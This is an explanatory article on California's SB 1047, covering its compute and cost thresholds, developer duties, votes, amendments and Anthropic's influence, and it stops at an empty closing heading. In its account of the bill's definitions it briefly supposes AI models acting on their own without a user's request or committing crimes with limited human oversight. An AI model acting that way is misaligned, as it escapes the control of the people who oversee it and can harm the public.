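# California's SB 1047 and the attempt to regulate only the most powerful AI models

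## What SB 1047 was and why it became a test

Senate Bill 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest and most expensive AI models. It was meant to prevent catastrophes, chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, to which an AI model materially contributed. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener that relies mainly on disclosure.

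Dozens of AI bills were moving through the California legislature in the spring of 2024. Some regulated particular uses of AI, such as automated decisions with serious consequences for individuals. Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered only a few models, selected by their size and cost, on the theory that these were the ones that might soon cause catastrophic damage. Much of the debate over the bill was about whether that theory is right. If it is, a government can address the worst risks of AI while placing little burden on the thousands of companies and researchers who build ordinary things with it.

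### Models, compute and weights

An AI model of the kind SB 1047 addressed is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how an input such as a question becomes an output such as an answer. A developer starts with random weights, runs an enormous amount of text through the model, and uses a program to adjust the weights slightly at each step so that the model's predictions improve. This process is called training, and the number of arithmetic operations it takes is called training compute.

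Compute interested legislators because it roughly predicts what a model will be able to do. In a statement included in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, Wiener wrote that average performance rises predictably with compute, while performance on any single task rises less predictably. A developer can therefore be fairly sure that a bigger model will be better overall, but has to test it to find out whether it will be better at a particular task, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

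Wiener said the largest models of the time had taken about 10^25 operations to train. The bill's threshold was ten times higher, at 10^26. Under the bill, a group of linked machines counted as a "computing cluster" only if it could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so training would take longer.

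A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. The committee's examples in April 2024 were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Newer models have long since overtaken all three, but a number written into a statute stays the same until someone changes it.

Anyone who holds a trained model's weights can train it further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. This can take very little data. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, compared the amounts used in training and fine-tuning. Leaked specifications, which the committee warned might not be entirely reliable, put GPT-4's original training data at 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behavior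 begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The first figure is 65 million times the second. A person with a small budget can therefore change the behavior of a model that cost someone else $100 million to build, and a law about dangerous models has to specify which of them is responsible for the result.

Who can do this depends on whether the weights are public. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers send in requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. In the 2024 debate, people usually called such models "open source". The Assembly committee noted that independent experts can examine an open model, which they cannot do with a closed one, but that people with bad intentions can also alter it. A company can switch off a model on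 its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded, a difference that mattered a good deal in the argument over SB 1047.

### Why a state bill had national reach

California is an obvious place to regulate AI companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area. But the bill was not limited to companies based in the state. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines a "developer" as a person who performs the initial training of a covered model, and a "person" as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group, with no geographic limit in either definition. A company in Seattle or Paris that trained such a model and offered it to Californians would have had good reason to think the law applied to it, although courts might have restricted how far a state can regulate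 conduct beyond its borders.

The cost of training would also have extended the bill's reach beyond California. A car maker can build a separate version of an engine for California, but a developer that has spent more than $100 million on a single training run is unlikely to repeat it for one state's customers. A rule about what must happen before training begins would therefore in practice govern the model wherever people used it. The developer could instead keep the model out of California, but it would give up a very large market. People outside the state understood this. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) described observers across the country as following the bill closely.

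Wiener argued for acting at state level because Congress probably would not act. In early 2024 the federal measures in place were guidance, company promises and one presidential order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a voluntary risk management framework in January 2023. In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had voluntarily committed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of very large models to report to the federal government on their training runs, security measures and safety test results. SB 1047 took its figure of 10^26 operations from that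 order.

None of this gave a court or an agency general power to block the release of a dangerous model. Companies faced no penalty for breaking their commitments. The order dealt with reporting, and a later president could cancel it, as President Trump did in January 2025. Supporters of the bill thought that existing rules were plainly inadequate and that the companies had already accepted the substance of the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee observed that the firms the bill would regulate had committed themselves to similar safeguards, and it quoted 2023 testimony in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called safety requirements for the most powerful models "vital". Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) that companies racing for market share could not be trusted to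 "grade their own homework".

Industry groups drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that federal agencies were already writing testing standards, that a second set from California would leave developers unsure which to follow, and that a patchwork of state laws would not benefit the country. The coalition wanted California to wait until the federal work was finished. Its position was reasonable in April 2024, but it assumed that the federal work would continue.

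### Sponsors, votes and dates

In Sacramento, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that propose or promote it. SB 1047 had three, and their reasons for supporting it differed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In 2023 the nonprofit organized a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of experts and executives, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group, stressed testing and monitoring. Economic Security California Action was worried about market power. It pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and it backed the early bill's rules on fair pricing. The same concern motivated the bill's proposal for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, which even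 one of the bill's leading opponents praised.

| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| 21 May 2024 | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 28 August 2024 | Assembly passes an amended version | 48–16 |
| 29 August 2024 | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes it | |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |

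The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). News reports gave different counts. Ghaffary (2024), reporting the same day, gave 41 to 9, and CalMatters (2024) gave 48 to 15. Forty-one is a bare majority of the 80-seat chamber, so the lower count may be a tally from the moment the bill had enough votes to pass. LegiScan's *Votes* lists the first Senate vote as 32 to 1 with seven senators absent, and the Assembly committee's analysis gives the same result. The last Senate vote was 30 to 9, according to the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which cites the page of the Senate's journal.

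Legislators' opposition to the bill came late. No committee member in either chamber voted against it until July, when one did in the Assembly Judiciary Committee. By mid-August, three members of Assembly Appropriations had voted no, and the noes on the Senate floor rose from one in May to nine by the end of the summer. The split crossed party lines. Seven of the Assembly's sixteen noes came from Democrats, while Devon Mathis, a Republican from Visalia, spoke in favor on the floor. The Assembly majority was well short of the 54 votes, two-thirds of the chamber, needed to override a veto.

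Legislators amended the bill ten times before passing it, five times in each chamber. Critics writing in April and September 2024 were therefore attacking rather different bills, and some of the best-known objections concern provisions that legislators had removed by the time the governor had to decide.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that the duties would fall on a "very small handful" of developers training the most costly models, and that the vast majority of startups and everyone who only builds applications would have no new duties. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, replied that the bill would have the effect of "freezing model innovation in its place". It argued that application developers benefit when many models compete for their business, and that special rules for the biggest models and their derivatives would lead to fewer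 new models from newcomers. In its view, this would strengthen the incumbents, and everyone downstream would pay more and get less.

These two claims can both be true. Wiener's was about who owes a legal duty, while the trade group's was about a law's effects, which can reach people to whom it assigns no duty. Suppose a law binds five companies, one of which publishes open-weight models that a thousand startups depend on. If that company stops publishing because it fears a lawsuit, the startups lose access to its new models, even though the law places no duty on them. Counting the companies a law covers is therefore a necessary first step, but it cannot settle the dispute.

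The supporters' case is stronger if the definitions exclude small developers and continue to do so as computing gets cheaper. It is also stronger if the duties resemble what large companies were already doing, so that compliance costs little compared with training. Another point in its favor would be if developers under a comparable law kept offering their models in California, publishing weights, and selling to startups on much the same terms as before.

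The most useful evidence for the opponents would show that the law directly affected people it didn't regulate, such as through a model that a company withheld, a contract that shifted legal risk to customers, or an investment that fell through solely because of the law. It would also help their case if the law's definitions turned out to cover ordinary fine-tuning, or if its threshold covered more companies each year. Predictions of harm are much weaker evidence, because both sides made plenty of them and many of the people making them had money or reputation at stake.

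Supporters could also be right about the bill's cost and still lose the argument. The Chamber of Commerce coalition held that size is a poor guide to danger, since a small model can be riskier than a large one. If so, a law aimed at the largest models might impose little burden but also provide little protection. A fair test of such a law has to cover whether it would have helped when something went wrong, as well as whether it avoided getting in the way the rest of the time.

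SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can observe what it would have done. The available evidence includes its text and the record since January 2026 of SB 53, which covers similar companies but requires less of them. Serious harm to startups or open models under SB 53 would be strong evidence against SB 1047, because even the less demanding law would have caused damage. An absence of harm would be weaker evidence in SB 1047's favor, because SB 53 largely omits the provisions that opponents feared most in 2024.

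## Which models the bill covered

Wiener's promise that only a handful of developers would have new duties depended on the bill's definition of a covered model. The California Legislature's final text defined it as a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A model had to meet both conditions, so a run of 2 × 10^26 operations that cost $90 million would have fallen outside the bill, as would a $150 million run that stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations.

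The bill required developers to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud compute (chips rented by the hour) at the start of training. A company that owned its chips, or a university that received them as a gift, would have used the same market price as a company that rented them. The developer's own estimate had to be reasonable, but no agency had to approve it before training began.

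Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning then took on a developer's duties for the new model.

The bill let state officials change only the compute figures. It required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating them by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the deadline, the original figures would stay in force. The dollar figures would rise with inflation from 2026, but otherwise only the legislature could change them. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) therefore told businesses that $100 million was the key figure to watch.

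### What 10^26 operations cost

The standard chip for training large models in 2024 was Nvidia's H100. In a large training run it performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. That is about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take roughly 69 million chip-hours. This costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, and less than $100 million at prices below about $1.44.

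| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Size a run had to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |

When computing costs more than $1.44, the compute condition decides whether the bill covers a model. Below that price, the dollar condition decides, and the smallest training run the bill covers gets larger as computing gets cheaper. Better training methods also reduce the operations needed to reach a given level of ability. Both trends would have narrowed the law's coverage of models at any given level of ability over time. Suppose a model with some worrying skill takes 2 × 10^26 operations and costs $278 million. If the operations needed and the price per operation both halve, an equally capable model costs $69 million, and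 its developer has no duties under the bill.

The agency could have done little about this. If it had decided in 2027 that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations were dangerous and had lowered the threshold to match, the bill still would not have covered a model trained with that much computation, because the run would have cost only about $42 million at $2 an hour. At that price, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the threshold below that would have brought in no more models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in June 2024 that the legislature might have to act again if the cost of a 10^26 run fell below $100 million and such models proved broadly dangerous.

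Some people thought the price had already fallen that far. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explained the thresholds in a March 2024 post, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He roughly estimated that a 10^26 run would cost $70 million, or $110 million on older chips, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. At the lower figure, a developer could have passed 10^26 that spring and still been well short of the dollar condition.

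Since then rental prices have mostly gone up. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted prices at 75 providers. The median price for chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. For the newest chips, it rose from $2.12 to $5.45. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the increase in H100 rents at 40 percent in early 2026, as demand for AI services soared. The computing marketplace Akash (2026) gave an average H100 price of $2.73 an hour in November. At that price, 10^26 operations would cost about $190 million.

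Newer chips also do more work in an hour, so the hourly price can mislead. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on further training of existing models, estimates that its largest run performed 4.6 × 10^23 operations in about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's newer B200 chips. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 19 million chip-hours and cost about $104 million at Sarı's median hourly price for the newest chips. Under the report's more cautious assumption about how busy the chips were, the cost would be about $230 million.

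The bill did not specify a type of chip, a length of contract or a price index, so a developer near the cost threshold would have had considerable leeway in estimating its costs. Even the average price of a single chip takes some work to calculate. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes combining quotes from large and small clouds, marketplaces and resellers with surveys of contract prices. The leeway would have mattered little to a company planning a $500 million run, but a company planning a $105 million run could probably have found a defensible average that put its model below the threshold.

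### From a performance test to a price floor

The bill Wiener introduced in February 2024 did not include the dollar figure. It covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or one that developers could reasonably expect to perform similarly on the usual benchmarks (standard tests of ability). It also covered a model that scored lower on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability. The April 16 version simplified the definition. It covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in any year, or one trained with enough computation that it should match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

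The similar-performance test would have widened the bill's reach as training methods improved. If they became ten times as efficient, a run of 10^25 operations could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26. That run would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour, which a well-funded startup could afford. The test would also have been hard to apply, because a developer would have had to predict its model's performance before training it and compare the prediction with a kind of model that was not yet publicly known to exist.

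The bill's sponsors had been describing covered models as ones that "would cost over $100,000,000 to train", and in June Wiener amended the bill to make that cost a legal condition. *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, published in the newsletter Transformer, quoted him telling a town hall, "We're not looking to cover startups." The amended bill also dropped the similar-performance test.

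| Version (2024) | Newly trained model | Fine-tuned copy of a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Over 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar performance or general capability | Always a derivative |
| April 16 | Over 10^26 operations, or performance expected of a 10^26 model in 2024 | Always a derivative |
| June 5 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | No longer a derivative above 25% of the original compute |
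| June 18 (committee text) | Same | New covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final | Same | New covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought the June change severely weakened it because the law would now become weaker over time instead of stronger. He conceded that the practical loss might be small, because the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million, and a developer whose model was clearly behind the leaders could have claimed an exemption from most duties under the earlier version anyway. He also thought the new floor refuted the claim that the bill would regulate academics and small businesses. That seems right as a statement about who owed duties.

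The bill gained its $10 million floor for fine-tuning in August. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, described the floor as permanent protection for people who build on open models, since no agency could change the figure. People often do not know how much fine-tuning an open model received before they downloaded it. Calvin explained that this earlier work would not count toward the threshold, because a person would become a developer only after personally using the entire threshold amount. He expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting a large run among themselves to avoid the rule.

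### How many models passed the threshold

Wiener's figure of about 10^25 operations for the largest models of early 2024 was probably too low. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, took 5 × 10^25 operations, half the bill's threshold. Its estimates for GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, both from 2024, are 3.8 × 10^25 each. None of its estimates for 2024 models is above 10^26. Based on these estimates, the bill would not have covered any publicly available model if it had been in force that year.

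The first model in Epoch's data to exceed the bill's compute threshold was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch also estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but labels that figure speculative. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. However, Epoch's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size could put GPT-4.5 above the threshold.

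Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 (plausibly from 10 to 80), and more than 200 by 2030. These projections extrapolate from past trends. Nobody outside the companies can give an exact count for late 2026, because the developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold the necessary details, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The true number might be below the trend, since large companies are putting much of their computing into experiments that make training more efficient rather than into ever larger runs, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

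### Four cases

The rule is easier to judge when applied to particular developers, again assuming H100 chips at $2 an hour.

SB 1047 would have covered some of a leading laboratory's models and not others. Training Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $640 million, so it was far above both of the bill's thresholds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the best models in the world when it came out in February 2025, but the bill would not have covered it. The business professor Ethan Mollick, in a note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), reported that Anthropic had told him it was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic also told him that its future models would be much bigger.

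A university group would have been far below the threshold. If it ran 1,000 H100s nonstop for three months, which is a lot of computing for academics, it would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations at a market cost of $4.3 million. At that rate, it would need almost eight years to reach 10^26. A public university might have been outside the bill in any case, because the definition of "person" covered only nongovernmental bodies.

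A startup that spends $1 million fine-tuning an open model gets about 7 × 10^23 operations, which is one-fortieth of the bill's computing threshold for fine-tuning, and its spending is a tenth of the cost threshold. This is still a serious project, somewhat larger than the *Thomson* run, but the startup would have had no duties as a developer. The fine-tuning rule could hardly have come into play in 2024 anyway, because it applied only to models that were already covered, and Llama 3.1-405B was not. Read literally, the final text did not count a copy fine-tuned this cheaply as a covered model derivative, although combining it with other software might have made it one.

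A company spending $15 million on fine-tuning is the closest of the four to a boundary. It clears the $10 million floor, but $15 million buys only about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, well short of 3 × 10^25, so its model would have remained a derivative of the original. To become a developer, the company would have had to spend about $42 million or wait for the price to fall to 72 cents an hour. The agency's power would have mattered in this case, because if it had lowered the fine-tuning figure to 10^25 in 2027, the company would have acquired the full duties of a developer without changing anything it did.

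### What counted as training

All these calculations assume that everyone knows which operations to count. The final text referred to a model "trained using a quantity of computing power" but did not specify which operations counted toward that quantity.

After the initial training on text, many developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that succeed. Suppose the first stage takes 8 × 10^25 operations and the reinforcement learning another 4 × 10^25. If both stages count as training the same model, they total more than 10^26 operations and cost about $167 million, so the model is covered. If reinforcement learning counts as a separate modification, the original model falls below the threshold, and the fine-tuning rule does not apply because it concerned only changes to models already covered.

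Synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model, is even harder to classify. A company might run a large model for 5 × 10^25 operations to write and check the problems on which it trains a smaller one. Those operations change none of the smaller model's weights, which is a good reason not to count them. But a court could still have counted them, because the smaller model might be much weaker without them and the bill instructed courts to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes.

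Computing spent on running a finished model clearly did not count. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds the same omission in European, federal and British thresholds. It argues that a developer can make up for a smaller training run by having the model reason for longer or try a problem many times, so an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24. At $2 an hour per chip, 10^24 operations cost about $1.4 million.

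## What developers owed and how the amendments changed it

A company whose model passed the thresholds would have had duties before it started training, and some would have lasted as long as the model was in use. The bill's final text required the developer to write a plan for avoiding catastrophe, follow it, and let outsiders check that it was doing so. Much of the bargaining over the amendments was about when the state could sue a developer for failing to meet these requirements.

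### Before training

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model, and every derivative it controlled, against theft, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to suit the risks, including "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled, well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services.

The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping training and all copies and derivatives of the model under the developer's control. Before a shutdown, it had to consider whether stopping the model might disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company relied on it.

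The most demanding item was the safety and security protocol, in which the developer had to describe its protections, its testing procedure, the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown, and how it could change the protocol. The tests had to account for what other people might do to the model later, such as fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools or removing its safeguards, and for the possibility that someone would use it to build another dangerous model. The protocol's requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was meeting them, and the developer had to make senior staff responsible for compliance.

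The developer then had to publish the protocol and send a copy to the Attorney General. It could make only the redactions reasonably needed to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the Attorney General could demand the full version. The developer had to publish an update within 30 days of any material change.

The bill did not specify which tests to run or which results should stop a release. The developer made those choices in its own protocol and then had to follow it. It also had to take reasonable care to adopt "other appropriate measures" against critical harm, so it could not assume that following a weak protocol would meet its duties.

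### Before use or release

Further duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. These duties covered internal use, so a laboratory that wanted to write its software with a new model would have had to finish the risk assessment first, even if it never planned to sell the model.

The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to record its tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting harm, back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release or use the model.

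That ban was stricter than the duties around it. If a developer tested carefully but missed something and released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the ban, read literally, would still have applied. However, a court might well have judged the risk by what the developer could have known at the time.

### After release

From January 1, 2026, the developer had to hire an independent auditor each year to examine its compliance and internal controls, and had to publish a redacted copy of the report. The developer did not need the auditor's approval to keep offering the model. The Government Operations Agency had until January 1, 2027 to issue binding rules for these audits, so auditors could have spent the first year with little guidance beyond the bill's reference to "best practices for auditors".

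The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance every year. The first was due within 30 days of the model's release or first use. The statement had to describe how the officer had checked compliance and assess both the harms the model could cause and the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent them.

Developers had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. An incident was an event that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm in one of several ways, including theft of the weights, failure of an important control, or a model acting on its own without a user's request.

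Companies also could not prevent employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. These protections extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. An employee could report any AI model that seemed to pose an unreasonable risk of such harm, even if the model was below the thresholds or the employer had broken no law. Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

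Some duties fell on companies that trained no covered models. Anyone operating a large computing cluster had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, assess whether they intended to train one, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the machines those customers were using. Wiener's "very small handful" referred to developers, but the bill would also have regulated cloud providers.

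### What counted as critical harm

Most of these duties refer to critical harm, which the bill defined as any of four kinds of harm that a covered model, or a derivative of one, had caused or materially enabled:

- mass casualties that result when someone makes or uses a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them
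- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill excluded harm from information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably get elsewhere. A model that repeated instructions from an ordinary library book would therefore not have caused critical harm under the bill, whatever the reader did with them. Calvin explained that without the words about an ordinary person, which were added late, a developer might have claimed the exclusion for knowledge that only specialists could find and use. If a model had combined obscure virology papers into a method for making a weapon, the harm would have counted even though each paper was public.

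Earlier versions had a much wider exclusion, counting a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this could excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because a person with a knife could cause similar harm. The committee narrowed the exclusion to public information but thought this was still imperfect, partly because some online information might itself come from another advanced model.

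Two more exclusions dealt with causation. Harm caused by a system that included a covered model did not count unless the model had contributed materially to the system's ability to cause it. Harm also did not count unless the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be liable, because its model made no real difference.

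### Who could sue, and for how much

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking its safety duties. Employees who suffered retaliation could ask a court for a temporary order to protect them. Accident victims kept any claims they had under other laws, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) noted that California already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care.

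The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty if a violation caused death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, or if it created an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be large enough to count as critical harm. A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the market cost of the computing used to train the model, and a later one up to 30 percent.

The developer of a model that cost $200 million in computing to train would face a penalty of at most $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a second. For Grok-3, at about $640 million, the limits would have been $64 million and $192 million. These penalties are small compared with the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent. A $20 million penalty is 4 percent of the $500 million in damage that could qualify as a critical harm. But the Attorney General could also seek damages, including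 punitive damages, and the bill set no cap on those.

The bill would also have made it hard for a developer to pass its liability to someone else. It would have voided any contract that made customers take on the developer's liability in exchange for access to the model. If a company had purposely and unreasonably set up subsidiaries to avoid paying, a court could have held the whole group responsible.

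The state could not collect a penalty for a violation that had caused no harm and posed no imminent threat, but it could still seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Press accounts tended to miss this. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, and Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, wrote that the state could seek an injunction only after one, but the final text contains neither limit.

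### How a court would judge reasonable care

Several of the duties required only "reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law. A court would ask whether the developer had been as careful as a reasonable person in its position would have been. It would not ask whether the developer had guaranteed a good result. The bill listed four factors for the court to consider:

- the quality of the developer's protocol
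- how faithfully the developer had followed it
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm

A company's protocol might call for two weeks of tests on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the company stops after three days to meet a launch date, and a terrorist group later uses the model to make such a weapon, the company would probably lose in court. Even if the protocol was good, the company did not follow it, its investigation was short, and its competitors may have finished similar tests. A company would have a much better defense if it had completed the two weeks of tests and the group had modified the model in a way nobody had thought of.

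The comparison with other developers would have been harder to apply, because only a few companies build such models. If they all tested badly, each could have said that its protocol was as good as the others'. The bill described the factors as "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still have found all of them careless. No company could have predicted how a judge would weigh the factors.

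### From the first texts to the last

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve texts of SB 1047, from the introduced bill of February 7 to the enrolled bill of September 3. Apart from the changes to the thresholds, the most important amendments came on April 16, June 20 and August 19.

The March version required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have or come close to having a hazardous capability, even after later modifications. A developer that could make the determination certified it under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. The April 16 amendment made the determination optional and renamed it the "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim it if the new model would be no more capable than one that clearly lacked hazardous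 capabilities. A developer that made an honest mistake could stay within the law by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and taking the model out of operation until it complied with all the duties.

The Chamber of Commerce complained that developers had to decide about the exemption before training a model, but could not know what the model would be able to do until they had trained it. It called this "a perpetual catch-22". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the position was impossible, but it proposed abolishing the exemption, so that every covered model would carry the full duties and the Chamber's members would have more to do. Wiener accepted the change at the June hearing, according to the transcript published by CalMatters.

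Other changes in June loosened the requirements instead. Until then, a developer could not begin training a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The committee's amendments dropped that rule but kept and strengthened the ban on use and release. The old text told developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, and after consulting a dictionary, the committee worried that this might only require them to try. Developers had also been required to implement all applicable guidance from the state and from federal standard-setters, but after June they only had to consider it.

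The committee's amendments would also have required developers, from 2028 onward, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. The final bill moved the start of mandatory audits up to 2026 but dropped the certificate, so an audit that found a problem could not by itself block a model's release.

Anthropic had the most influence on the August amendments. In a July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the company offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes (Anthropic, 2024). Wiener announced his amendments on August 15, and they appeared in the bill's August 19 text.

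| Provision | April 16 | June 20 | August 19 | Who asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety determination before training | Optional exemption; mandatory determination in earlier texts | Abolished | Same | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, after the Chamber of Commerce's complaint |
| Training despite unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban on training; use and release still banned | Same | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
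| Compliance document | Certified under penalty of perjury | Same | Signed statement | Anthropic |
| State body | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Division in the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | No division; agency works under a nine-member board | The committee in June; Anthropic asked for the division's removal |
| Legal standard | Reasonable assurance | Same | Reasonable care | Anthropic, among others |
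| Penalties before harm | Allowed for any violation | Same | Only for an imminent threat | Anthropic |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" may have been smaller than it sounds. Under the June text, reasonable assurance already did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Still, the amendment shifted the standard from how a model would behave to what its developer did. Calvin explained that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. Reasonable care also had a long history in the courts, so lawyers would have had a better idea of what it meant.

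Crouse noted that, with the perjury clause removed, the new statements lacked the same legal weight, but Calvin pointed out that developers who lied would still be subject to existing law on filing false documents with a public agency.

The Frontier Model Division lost its name and many of its powers. Its three most important jobs (updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors) went to the Government Operations Agency. The Board of Frontier Models was to include experts in weapons, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and AI safety, along with people from academia, industry and the open-source community. The industry member could not have a financial interest in any company the board regulated, which would have ruled out most people who had built a covered model.

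The August amendments nearly reversed the conditions for penalties and injunctions. Under the April version, the state could seek a penalty for any violation, but a court could issue an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final version required harm or an imminent threat for penalties but not for injunctions. The amendments also removed two remedies named in earlier versions, an order to delete a model's weights and an order for a full shutdown.

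### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

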